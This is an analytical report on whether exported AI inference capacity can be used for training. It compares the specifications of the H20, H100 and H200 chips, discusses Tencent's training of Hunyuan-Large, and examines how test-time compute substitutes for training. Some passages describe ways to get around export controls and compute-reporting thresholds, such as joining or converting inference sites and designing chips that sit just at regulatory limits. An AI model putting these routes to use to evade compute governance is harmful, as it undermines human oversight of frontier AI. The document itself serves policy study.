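# Whether Exported AI Inference Capacity Can Be Used for Training, and What That Means for Export Policy

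## Training, inference and the export policies that rely on the difference

The United States controls exports of the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use these chips both to make AI models, which is called training, and to run them, which is called inference. Several recent American export policies, some adopted and some only proposed, let chips go abroad for inference while trying to keep the capacity to train the most capable ("frontier") models in the United States and a few allied countries. These policies work only if the capacity exported for inference is not used for training. Fungibility is the degree to which the same computing capacity can be switched between the two uses, and how much is lost in the switch.

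### What the chips compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a token, the chips run the text so far through the weights, layer by layer, multiplying and adding to calculate a probability for every possible next token. This computation is called the forward pass. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Inference means running a model in this way, for any purpose, with its weights fixed. Inference that answers users' requests is also called serving.

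Training is computation that changes a model's weights. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the chips run a forward pass over existing text and compare the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next. A backward pass then goes back through the layers to find which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error. The software adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process on the next batch of text. Training therefore includes the forward pass, which is all that inference needs.

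Researchers usually estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter in the forward pass, or about 2N operations per token for N active parameters. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token; many models use only some of their parameters for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the chips must calculate how the error depends on the inputs to each layer as well as on the weights. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens. Researchers still use this estimate. For example, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports all its pre-training compute this way,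 while noting that actual compute varies with the implementation.

These estimates need two corrections. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them, which adds a second forward pass and brings training to about 8N. The estimates also leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper put attention at under 10% of the total for its models, but the share grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a formula in which attention increases the computation in each layer by a fraction s/6h, where s is the number of tokens in the sequence and h is the width of the model. For a width of 8,192, attention adds about 4% for a 2,000-token text and doubles the computation for a text of 49,000 tokens. Models that write out long reasoning can reach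 such lengths, although newer designs reduce the computation attention needs. The attention correction applies to both the forward and backward passes, so it doesn't change the three-to-one ratio between training and inference.

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to generate one token, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ to generate a 1,000-token answer. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as generating 30 billion such answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would perform that many operations in a month. A data center that can generate 30 trillion tokens can therefore perform enough operations to train the same model on 10 trillion. Whether it could do so in practice is less clear, because text generation is often limited by how fast chips can read their memory, while training requires chips to exchange a great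 deal of data with one another.

### Why policy treated them as separate

For years, developers trained a frontier model as a single job spread across thousands of chips. Each chip processes a share of the batch, and the chips must combine their results before the next step so that they all hold the same updated weights. One slow link delays the whole run, so developers put the chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. Inference requests, by contrast, are independent of each other, and a server or a small group of servers can hold a complete copy of the model, so the copies can sit in different countries.

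Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a single training run then needed far more computing power ("compute") than a single inference. Later refinements, such as fine-tuning, typically took much less compute than pre-training. They also wrote that network traffic differed, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

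Two other observations in the same work fit less well with a clean separation between training and inference. Across all requests, inference already used most AI compute, so the supposedly harmless use was the larger one. Amazon's cloud division had estimated that inference made up 90% of its own workload. Large-scale inference also ran on high-performance systems in data centers, as training did, so much of the difference lay in how people used the equipment.

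Governments could still treat training and inference as separable as long as models' capabilities came mainly from training. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the reasoning, a few large laboratories defined the frontier with a few very long training runs, so a government that could see or prevent those runs had some control over the frontier. Inference looked like ordinary commerce because it spread the benefits of models that already existed.

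### The export hedge

An export hedge is an export policy meant to produce an acceptable outcome whether AI advances slowly, which would make worldwide adoption matter most, or fast, which would make frontier capability matter most. It appeals because people in Washington disagree about the pace, and that disagreement drives much of what they recommend. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts to describe a camp that favours control and a camp that favours diffusion. Advocates of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a brief lead very valuable. Advocates of diffusion tend to compare AI with electricity. They expect the gains to take decades to spread and to go to the countries that use AI across their economies.

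In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) make the general case for hedging. (Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.) They ask whether AI will advance rapidly to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. They advise governments to pick the most likely world as a base case, look for policies that would also work in the others, and ask which policies they could reverse if the base case proved wrong.

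If progress is slow, the benefit of the hedge comes from wider adoption of American AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise compares the contest to a marathon of diffusion. Inference capacity is the natural export for this purpose. As the Carnegie article points out, inference may in some scenarios need fewer cutting-edge chips than frontier training, so Chinese suppliers could also compete soonest in inference. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) goes further and supports looser controls on sales to China itself, arguing that AI progress had levelled off. Models have improved quickly since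 then, which weakens that premise but not the conditional argument in the title.

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying "subfrontier levels of compute" to partners elsewhere. This is a hedge because, if AI progress is fast, frontier training will have stayed at home. The Biden administration introduced a version of this policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration repealed it that May. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule's designers wanted to keep the largest clusters and the most powerful systems in the United States and a small group of allies, while letting most commercial shipments go ahead largely unimpeded.

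The two halves of the policy don't depend equally on the distinction between training and inference. Exports can win customers in a slow world even if every exported chip is good for training, but in a fast world the policy fails if the exported capacity adds much to someone else's frontier capability. The halves also conflict somewhat, because more successful exports put more computing power abroad. Delivered chips are hard to take back, which counts against exporting them under Sullivan and Feldman's test of reversibility. Rented capacity does better on that test, at least while the provider controls the building. Even if exported capacity could not be used for training at all, a rival could still gain from training done in the United States by copying or stealing the model.

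### Three forms of the policy

A government can let a rival buy chips that suit inference better than training. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht reconstructs the best argument for doing so, without ultimately endorsing it. The paper concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On this argument, a rival who can import only such chips can run AI throughout its economy but lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. The argument is also that China would take a refusal to sell them as a sign that American policy had moved from slowing its frontier research to slowing its growth, and might respond drastically. The seller has little control over how the chip is used after delivery, so this policy depends on the chip's design making it poor at training.

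Another approach is to put inference data centers in partner countries. American companies get land, electricity and foreign capital, and the host gets computing power and closer ties to American suppliers. The largest example is a preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates, reportedly for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025). An 80,000 Hours interview with Leicht covers a bargain called compute-for-access, in which a country builds data centers to relieve the American laboratories' shortage of inference capacity and asks for guaranteed access to their best models in return. The chips in partner countries may be as good for training as any in the United States, so the safeguards have to depend on who operates the site, what the licence says and who may rent the machines. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals by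 requiring licences for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries such as China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Governments also write rules that apply only when someone trains a large model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations. Neither measure was strictly an export control, but the American order covered foreign customers who rented American computing power for training on that scale. It also required reports on any cluster in a single data center that had fast internal links and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations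 a second. Such a cluster, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the reporting threshold for training in about 12 days. Ansari notes that neither measure covers inference. A customer could rent any amount of it, at home or abroad, without reaching either training threshold.

### The objection

Critics reply that all of this rests on an outdated view of how models gain their abilities. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues against selling chips to China on the grounds that the controls took shape when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, whereas inference is now becoming central to progress. If so, exporting inference capacity also exports some of the ability to improve models, which the policy is meant to keep at home. The objection combines three claims that people on both sides often conflate: that inference substitutes for training, that inference is part of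 training, and that inference sites can be joined or converted for training.

Keeping the three claims separate helps because they call for different remedies. If an inspector could prove that no chip in an exported data center had ever run a backward pass, that would show that nobody had converted the site to training, but it would not address the other two claims.

*Inference substitutes for training.* A model may solve harder problems if it writes longer reasoning or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Someone with a weaker model and plenty of inference capacity might then match a stronger model without changing the weaker model's weights. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio surely varies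 by task. But if the claim holds even roughly, thresholds on training compute miss some of the most capable systems. It would also change the purpose of export controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the historian Chris Miller asks whether the argument then becomes more about a country's general productivity and less about particular military uses.

*Inference is part of training.* In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, as is writing text for another model to learn from. A data center abroad could do this work and send the results to a smaller site that updates the weights. Leicht concedes part of the point, describing the H20 as a chip for "deploying and improving already-pretrained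 models". The remaining dispute is over how much of the total work can move this way, and whether the site updating the weights would still need chips that the rival cannot get.

*Inference sites can be joined or converted.* A data center's operator or tenant could stop serving users and start training. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* observes that nothing stops the buyers of American chips from training their own models on them. Advocates of control warn in the Carnegie article that a host government could also seize a site if it thought a major breakthrough was close. Several sites, each too small to matter alone, might train one model together if they needed to exchange data only rarely. The American reporting rule would have had trouble covering such a group, because it defined a large cluster as one housed in a single building. Detecting a change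 of use is also difficult. Sastry and colleagues thought that patterns of network traffic might help to tell training from inference, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem, along with the question of which chip and cluster specifications matter for training.

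## What makes a chip better at inference than at training

The same chip can do training and inference, but the two jobs rely most heavily on different parts of it. An AI chip has arithmetic units, fast memory beside them, and links to other chips. Designers can enlarge or shrink each part separately, so they can build a chip that does one job well and the other slowly.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

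Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can run them through each layer together and use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. In the second stage, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each token. It also has to fetch the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text.

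A model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active and stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, performs about 200 billion operations to generate one token. This requires reading 100 billion bytes of weights, so the model performs about two operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 590 such operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A group of H100s serving a single user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity and spend the rest of the time waiting for memory.

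Operators reduce the waste by handling many requests in one batch, so that each weight they fetch serves every request. At a batch size of about 295, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth would limit the H100's speed. Real services often use smaller batches. Each request has its own KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chip must read per request, and the caches may fill the memory before the batch is large enough. Many current models also use only some of their weights for each token. Different requests use different weights, so the chip reads most of the model but does little arithmetic with each part.

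*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates memory-reading and arithmetic times for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters of which 37 billion are active, running on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips. With 64 requests of 8,192 tokens each, generating the next token for all of them takes at least 19.7 milliseconds of memory reading and 3.0 milliseconds of arithmetic. When every layer is split across all 16 chips, as in this calculation, only about 70 such requests fit in memory at once. These calculated minimum times are consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that typical use of a chip's arithmetic capacity is about 10% when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

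Training resembles prefill because the text already exists, so the software can process many tokens at once. Each weight the chip reads supports thousands of operations, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Training also needs fast interconnect among all its chips and much more memory per parameter than serving. A common 16-bit training recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its proposed change, a more precise copy and two running averages, whereas a served model may need only one byte per parameter.

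Fast interconnect also matters for inference once a model is too large for one server, but only within the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. In Liu's example, exchanging data between the chips takes another 8.9 milliseconds per token, some of which can overlap with reading memory.

### The H100, H20 and H200

The H20 is the chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and H200, and its H20 figures come from Liu and from a 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

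| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 8-bit operations per byte read | 590 | 74 | 412 |
| Links to chips in the same server (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
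| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |

Nvidia advertises arithmetic speeds for the H100 and H200 that are twice those in the table. The advertised speeds assume that two of every four weights are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. Large models don't usually meet that condition in training, so the table gives the lower speeds. Lenovo Press lists both for the H200. Comparing the H100's advertised speed with an H20 speed that doesn't assume zeros makes the gap look twice as large as it is.

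The US export rules measure a chip's arithmetic speed by its TPP. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score at both lengths. TPP doesn't include memory, so the H100 and H200 have identical scores.

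The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119% of its memory bandwidth, so it should generate text about 19% faster when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Advocates of tighter controls cite almost the same advantage. IFP says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who wrote "over 20%" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* before the chip had gone into mass production. ChinaTalk says the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second at peak, with 25% less delay between tokens when batches are small.

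The H20's 20% lead does not hold for all inference. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, and ignoring the KV cache, the H20 keeps its full lead up to a batch of 37 requests, where its arithmetic units reach their limit. The H100 matches it at about 44 requests and is 6.7 times as fast at about 295. The H20 is also much slower at prefill. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running at half their peak speed would need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,192-token prompt, and 16 H100s about 38. A service with long prompts and short answers would perform badly on H20s.

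These break-even points depend on model design. According to ChinaTalk, a DeepSeek technique that shrinks the KV cache by more than 90% makes short and medium-length tasks more limited by arithmetic speed, which favours the H100. Liu's example includes that technique, and memory is still the bottleneck. At the example's length, arithmetic would take longer than reading the weights only in batches above about 225, and only 70 fit. How much a buyer gains from an "inference chip" therefore depends on the models and tasks the buyer runs, and developers keep changing the models.

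The H20's weakness for training is its slow arithmetic. It has the same fast links within a server as the H100, which gives it 6.7 times as much link capacity relative to its arithmetic, so those links should rarely slow it down. But a buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, along with the servers, power and network ports to run them. The chips alone would cost about $80,000 at the average price of roughly $12,000 each that IFP assumes.

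The H200 is better than the H100 at inference and no worse at training. Nvidia reports that it runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although its bandwidth is only 43% higher. Nvidia ran that test with batches of 32 on the H200 and 8 on the H100, so much of the gain came from having room for more requests. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and links as the H100, which makes it at least as good for training. Calling it an inference chip would fairly describe the upgrade, but a buyer could still use it to train any model that an H100 can train.

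### Training on the H20

The best-known evidence that someone has trained a large model on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model has 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained it on H20s, and took this as a sign that hardware controls were failing.

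The documentation that Tencent published with the model mentions H20s, and Gupta and colleagues interpret this as an explicit statement that Tencent trained the model on them. They also checked which chips the code could have run on. It calls a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and switches on a form of direct data transfer between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data center products. The scripts assume eight chips per server and a fast network between servers. Several chips fit this evidence, including the A100, the H100 and the H20. Gupta and colleagues say that the code cannot narrow the list further, so the identification of the H20 depends on the documentation.

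IFP relies on a copy of the same repository but notes that the instructions mentioning H20s cover only fine-tuning, not pre-training. Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent also used A100s for an image model that year, and that a team apparently connected with the company used H100s. Tencent could have pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on those chips and fine-tuned it on H20s. The documentation is good evidence that Tencent did some training on H20s, but the claim that it used them for all of the model's training is a plausible inference by outsiders.

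A cluster of H20s could feasibly have trained the model, which reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. IFP considers a cluster of about 2,700 H20s, the size above which American rules would have classed a Chinese cluster as a supercomputer. At full speed, it would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second and finish in 101 days. No cluster runs at full speed, so IFP assumes 40% to 90% of that speed and estimates that training would take four to nine months, probably closer to nine. The same number of H100s at 40% of full speed would take about 38 days.

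IFP also argues that Tencent probably had a larger cluster, because DeepSeek had trained a model of about the same size in under two months on 2,048 H800s, an earlier export version of the H100. This argument assumes that Tencent used H20s for pre-training, so it can't be evidence of that. If Tencent did use them, finishing in two months at 40% of full speed would have taken about 11,400 H20s, and Nvidia made at least a million of them in 2024.

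Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success mainly to clever software, and say the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. According to the chips' specifications, the figure is 15% for the arithmetic that training needs. The techniques they list, such as 16-bit arithmetic and splitting the model's data across many chips, are also standard on H100s, so they don't close the gap. A developer with H20s has to make up the difference with more chips or more time.

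Weak chips can still provide a lot of computing power in large numbers. In its later paper, IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s would be installed by the end of 2025. Together they would match the arithmetic speed of roughly 218,000 H100s, a little more than the 200,000 or so chips that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in its Colossus cluster in early 2025. They would match the memory bandwidth of about 1.7 million H100s. Nobody has put all the H20s in one place, and a single run across so many chips would lose considerable speed to communication between them, so the 218,000 figure is an upper bound on what they could do together.

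### Designing chips under export limits

The H20 might have suited one set of rules by chance. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) looked beyond a single chip, searching through possible designs that would comply with American limits on TPP, the bandwidth of a chip's external links, and performance density (roughly TPP divided by chip area). The best compliant designs improved prefill by 4% and decode by 27% compared with an existing restricted chip.

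A cap on arithmetic leaves designers little room to speed up prefill, which depends on arithmetic, but better memory can still speed up decode. The study measured only inference, but training would probably behave more like prefill because it also needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, so such caps restrict training more than text generation. Patel and colleagues had described Nvidia taking the same approach in commercial chips, which sat right at the limits for peak speed and density.

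Ning and Wentzlaff also tested whether regulators could use better measures. Chips with similar theoretical speeds can perform very differently on real work. Combining theoretical speed with features of a chip's architecture narrowed that spread by a factor of up to 42.4. They suggest that regulators could use such combined measures to distinguish gaming chips from AI chips by design, whereas existing rules rely partly on how the maker markets them. Separating inference chips from training chips would be harder because the two jobs have much in common.

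The same two researchers worked with Zhang and Patel on SPAD, which uses one chip for prefill and another for decode (summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *Heterogeneous System With Specialized HW For Disaggregated LLM Inference*). In simulations, the prefill chip was 8% faster at prefill than an H100 and its hardware cost 52% less, while the decode chip reached 97% of the H100's decode performance with a 28% lower power limit. Although each chip was designed for one stage of inference, operators could move either to the other stage if demand changed and still pay 11–43% less for hardware.

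### Chips built for inference

ChinaTalk estimates that the arithmetic speed of AI chips has tripled every two years while memory bandwidth has grown about 1.6 times, so each generation leaves more of its arithmetic capacity unused during decode, when the model generates text. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that mainstream chips have far more arithmetic capacity than decode needs and too little memory. During 2026, several companies began to offer separate hardware for prefill and decode, the two stages of inference, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). Some of these products can't train a large model in practice, although the systems they belong to often can.

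The most extreme design builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits. The chip can't train that model because the weights can't change. It is also of little use for generating the model's rollouts, the attempts that reinforcement learning scores, because it would still be running the old version after the first few updates. It could, however, generate text for training other models and score their attempts.

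Groq, a company whose inference technology Nvidia has licensed, keeps the weights in small, very fast memory on the chip itself. Its first chip could read this memory at 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but held only 230 megabytes. This small capacity is the obstacle to training, since the chip's 16-bit arithmetic speed, 188 trillion operations a second, is higher than the H20's. The newer Groq 3 has half a gigabyte per chip and 128 gigabytes in a rack of 256. One rack could hold a model of 100 billion parameters at one byte each. Training commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter, so the same model would fill 13 racks, even without counting intermediate results. Groq chips should be good at producing rollouts, as long as the operator reloads the weights after each update.

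Nvidia pairs Groq 3 racks with its Vera Rubin NVL72 system rather than offering them as a replacement for its ordinary chips. The NVL72 handles prefill and part of decode, and Nvidia describes it as a general-purpose machine for training and inference. A customer who bought the pair for inference would therefore also own a training system. Amazon's cloud division has a similar arrangement. It does prefill on its own Trainium3, which is named for training, and generates tokens on chips from Cerebras, another specialist in on-chip memory.

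Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) have moved towards inference while giving up less of their ability to train. The seventh generation performs 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and reads memory at 7.4 terabytes a second, or about 620 operations per byte. That is slightly more arithmetic per byte than the H100 performs, so this TPU suits training as well as rollouts. Google has since divided its TPUs into separate lines for training and inference. An inference TPU would lose the ability to train only if Google left out something training needs, such as large memory or fast links among many chips. Serving the largest models requires both, so the inference line can probably train too, at a higher cost than the training line.

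Huawei has split its Ascend 950 between the two stages of inference, with one version for prefill and recommendation systems and another for decode and training. The split makes sense because these workloads need different memory. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* explains that expensive high-bandwidth memory is very valuable for training and decode but goes largely unused in prefill, so a prefill chip can use a cheaper kind. The decode version can therefore both train and generate rollouts. The prefill version could do some training if it has enough memory and fast enough links, but it would be slow at rollouts. An earlier Huawei chip, the 910C, shows how easily results for one use are applied to the other. While comparing chips for training, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek's finding that the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance. ChinaTalk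 and IFP report the same 60% as a measure of inference.

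## How reasoning models turn inference into capability

A model often does better on a hard problem if it generates more text before answering, even though its weights stay the same. Developers therefore train reasoning models to write out long intermediate reasoning, and users can choose how much compute to use on each question. Two people running identical weights can get quite different performance, depending on how many chips they have.

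### Ways to spend more inference on a problem

The simplest way to turn inference into capability is to let a single attempt run longer. The model generates each step from the text it has already produced, so it can build on intermediate results and go back to correct mistakes. A model acting as an agent also runs programs or searches files along the way, and the results are added to that text.

An operator can also have a model attempt the same problem many times. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88%. This only helps if something can pick out the correct attempt, such as software tests or a program that checks proofs. Without a checker, the operator can take the most common answer, but this fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular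 wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the operator more likely to choose the wrong answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes a mixed method, in which the software searches over unfinished attempts.

Teams of agents combine these methods. One agent splits a job into parts, hands them to other copies of the model, and checks their results. Latent.Space's newsletter article *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model could direct and evaluate other agents and stay coherent over billions of tokens. The article is based on its writers' early use of the model, which took more than 20 billion tokens, but it does not plot performance against tokens, so the evidence for teams is thinner than for single agents.

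None of these methods needs a backward pass, so a data center can use them to produce valuable answers without training a model. When the job ends, the model is as capable as it was before, though someone could use the answers to train a model.

### Measured gains

In September 2024, OpenAI published a chart of its first reasoning model, o1, on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from the chart that accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference, though OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Snell and co-authors found in 2024 that a small model with extra inference could match a larger one on some problems. They also found that each tenfold increase in tokens raised accuracy by about the same number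 of points.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful recent curves of model scores against inference compute. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model submit answers repeatedly and plotted its average score against the total tokens it had used, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the average gain in score between the largest token budget evaluators usually allow and the largest in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

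| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
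| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores look flat only because evaluators already allow large budgets. The study raised the budget by 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores did level off, at least under this method. Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

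Extra inference has also helped a great deal in cybersecurity. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when agents attacking simulated networks had 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

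With the computation needed to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, an operator could instead make 600,000 attempts at cyber tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours. Each attempt would use 50 million tokens, and about four in five would succeed.

### Where the gains stop

Extra inference helps most when the model can get feedback on whether its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct. Splitting the exam's token budget among ten attempts, instead of using it all on one, raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, but a user would need a way to recognise the right answer among the ten. On HealthBench, models often reached a good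 answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a fairly small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with up to 16,000 tokens per AIME problem and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro lost accuracy at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The extra text may introduce wrong alternatives after the model has found the correct answer.

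A weak model may gain almost nothing from a larger token budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, barely rose as its budget grew, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. Repeated attempts don't help if a model has no chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that larger models in the family it studied could solve harder problems but used tokens hardly more efficiently.

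Operators also have to pay for extra inference on every query. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over everyone who uses it, but an operator who needs a million tokens for one good answer needs roughly another million for the next. Whether inference is a good substitute for training therefore depends on how many questions the operator wants to answer.

### Exchanging training for inference

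Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far each kind of compute can replace the other. Their rule of thumb is that a technique can cut one kind of compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. The range varies a lot between techniques. When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000, but this would take a million times more inference compute. When answers are hard to check, it could cut training compute only by a factor of 10, with about 28 times more inference compute.

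Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule against public results for newer models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens for a tenth of the training. The article puts this at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. The ratio is rough because outsiders have to estimate training compute for most closed models, whose developers don't disclose it. The ratio also counts tokens rather than operations, and a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token.

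Suppose an operator has a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and wants to match one trained with ten times as much. Training the better model would take another 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Alternatively, the operator could use 14,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, which adds about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations each time. The extra inference would equal the training it replaced after about 21 billion answers. A service giving a billion answers a day would get there in three weeks, so it should train the better model. An intelligence agency with a million hard questions would spend about one twenty-thousandth as much on extra inference as on the training. (These figures ignore attention and assume that both models cost the same per token. Neither simplification changes the comparison much.)

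Epoch AI applies the same logic to a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If a tenfold increase in one can replace a tenfold increase in the other, the developer could get the same performance with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Large commercial developers should therefore divide their compute fairly evenly between training and inference. A rival that can't train at scale may have to rely more on inference and use more compute overall, but this is still worthwhile if it has relatively few important questions to answer.

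### Ord's argument about governance

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that this exchange undermines AI policy. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which pre-training improves models only slowly and most progress comes from using more compute on each answer. In Ord's example, training-compute thresholds would miss a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

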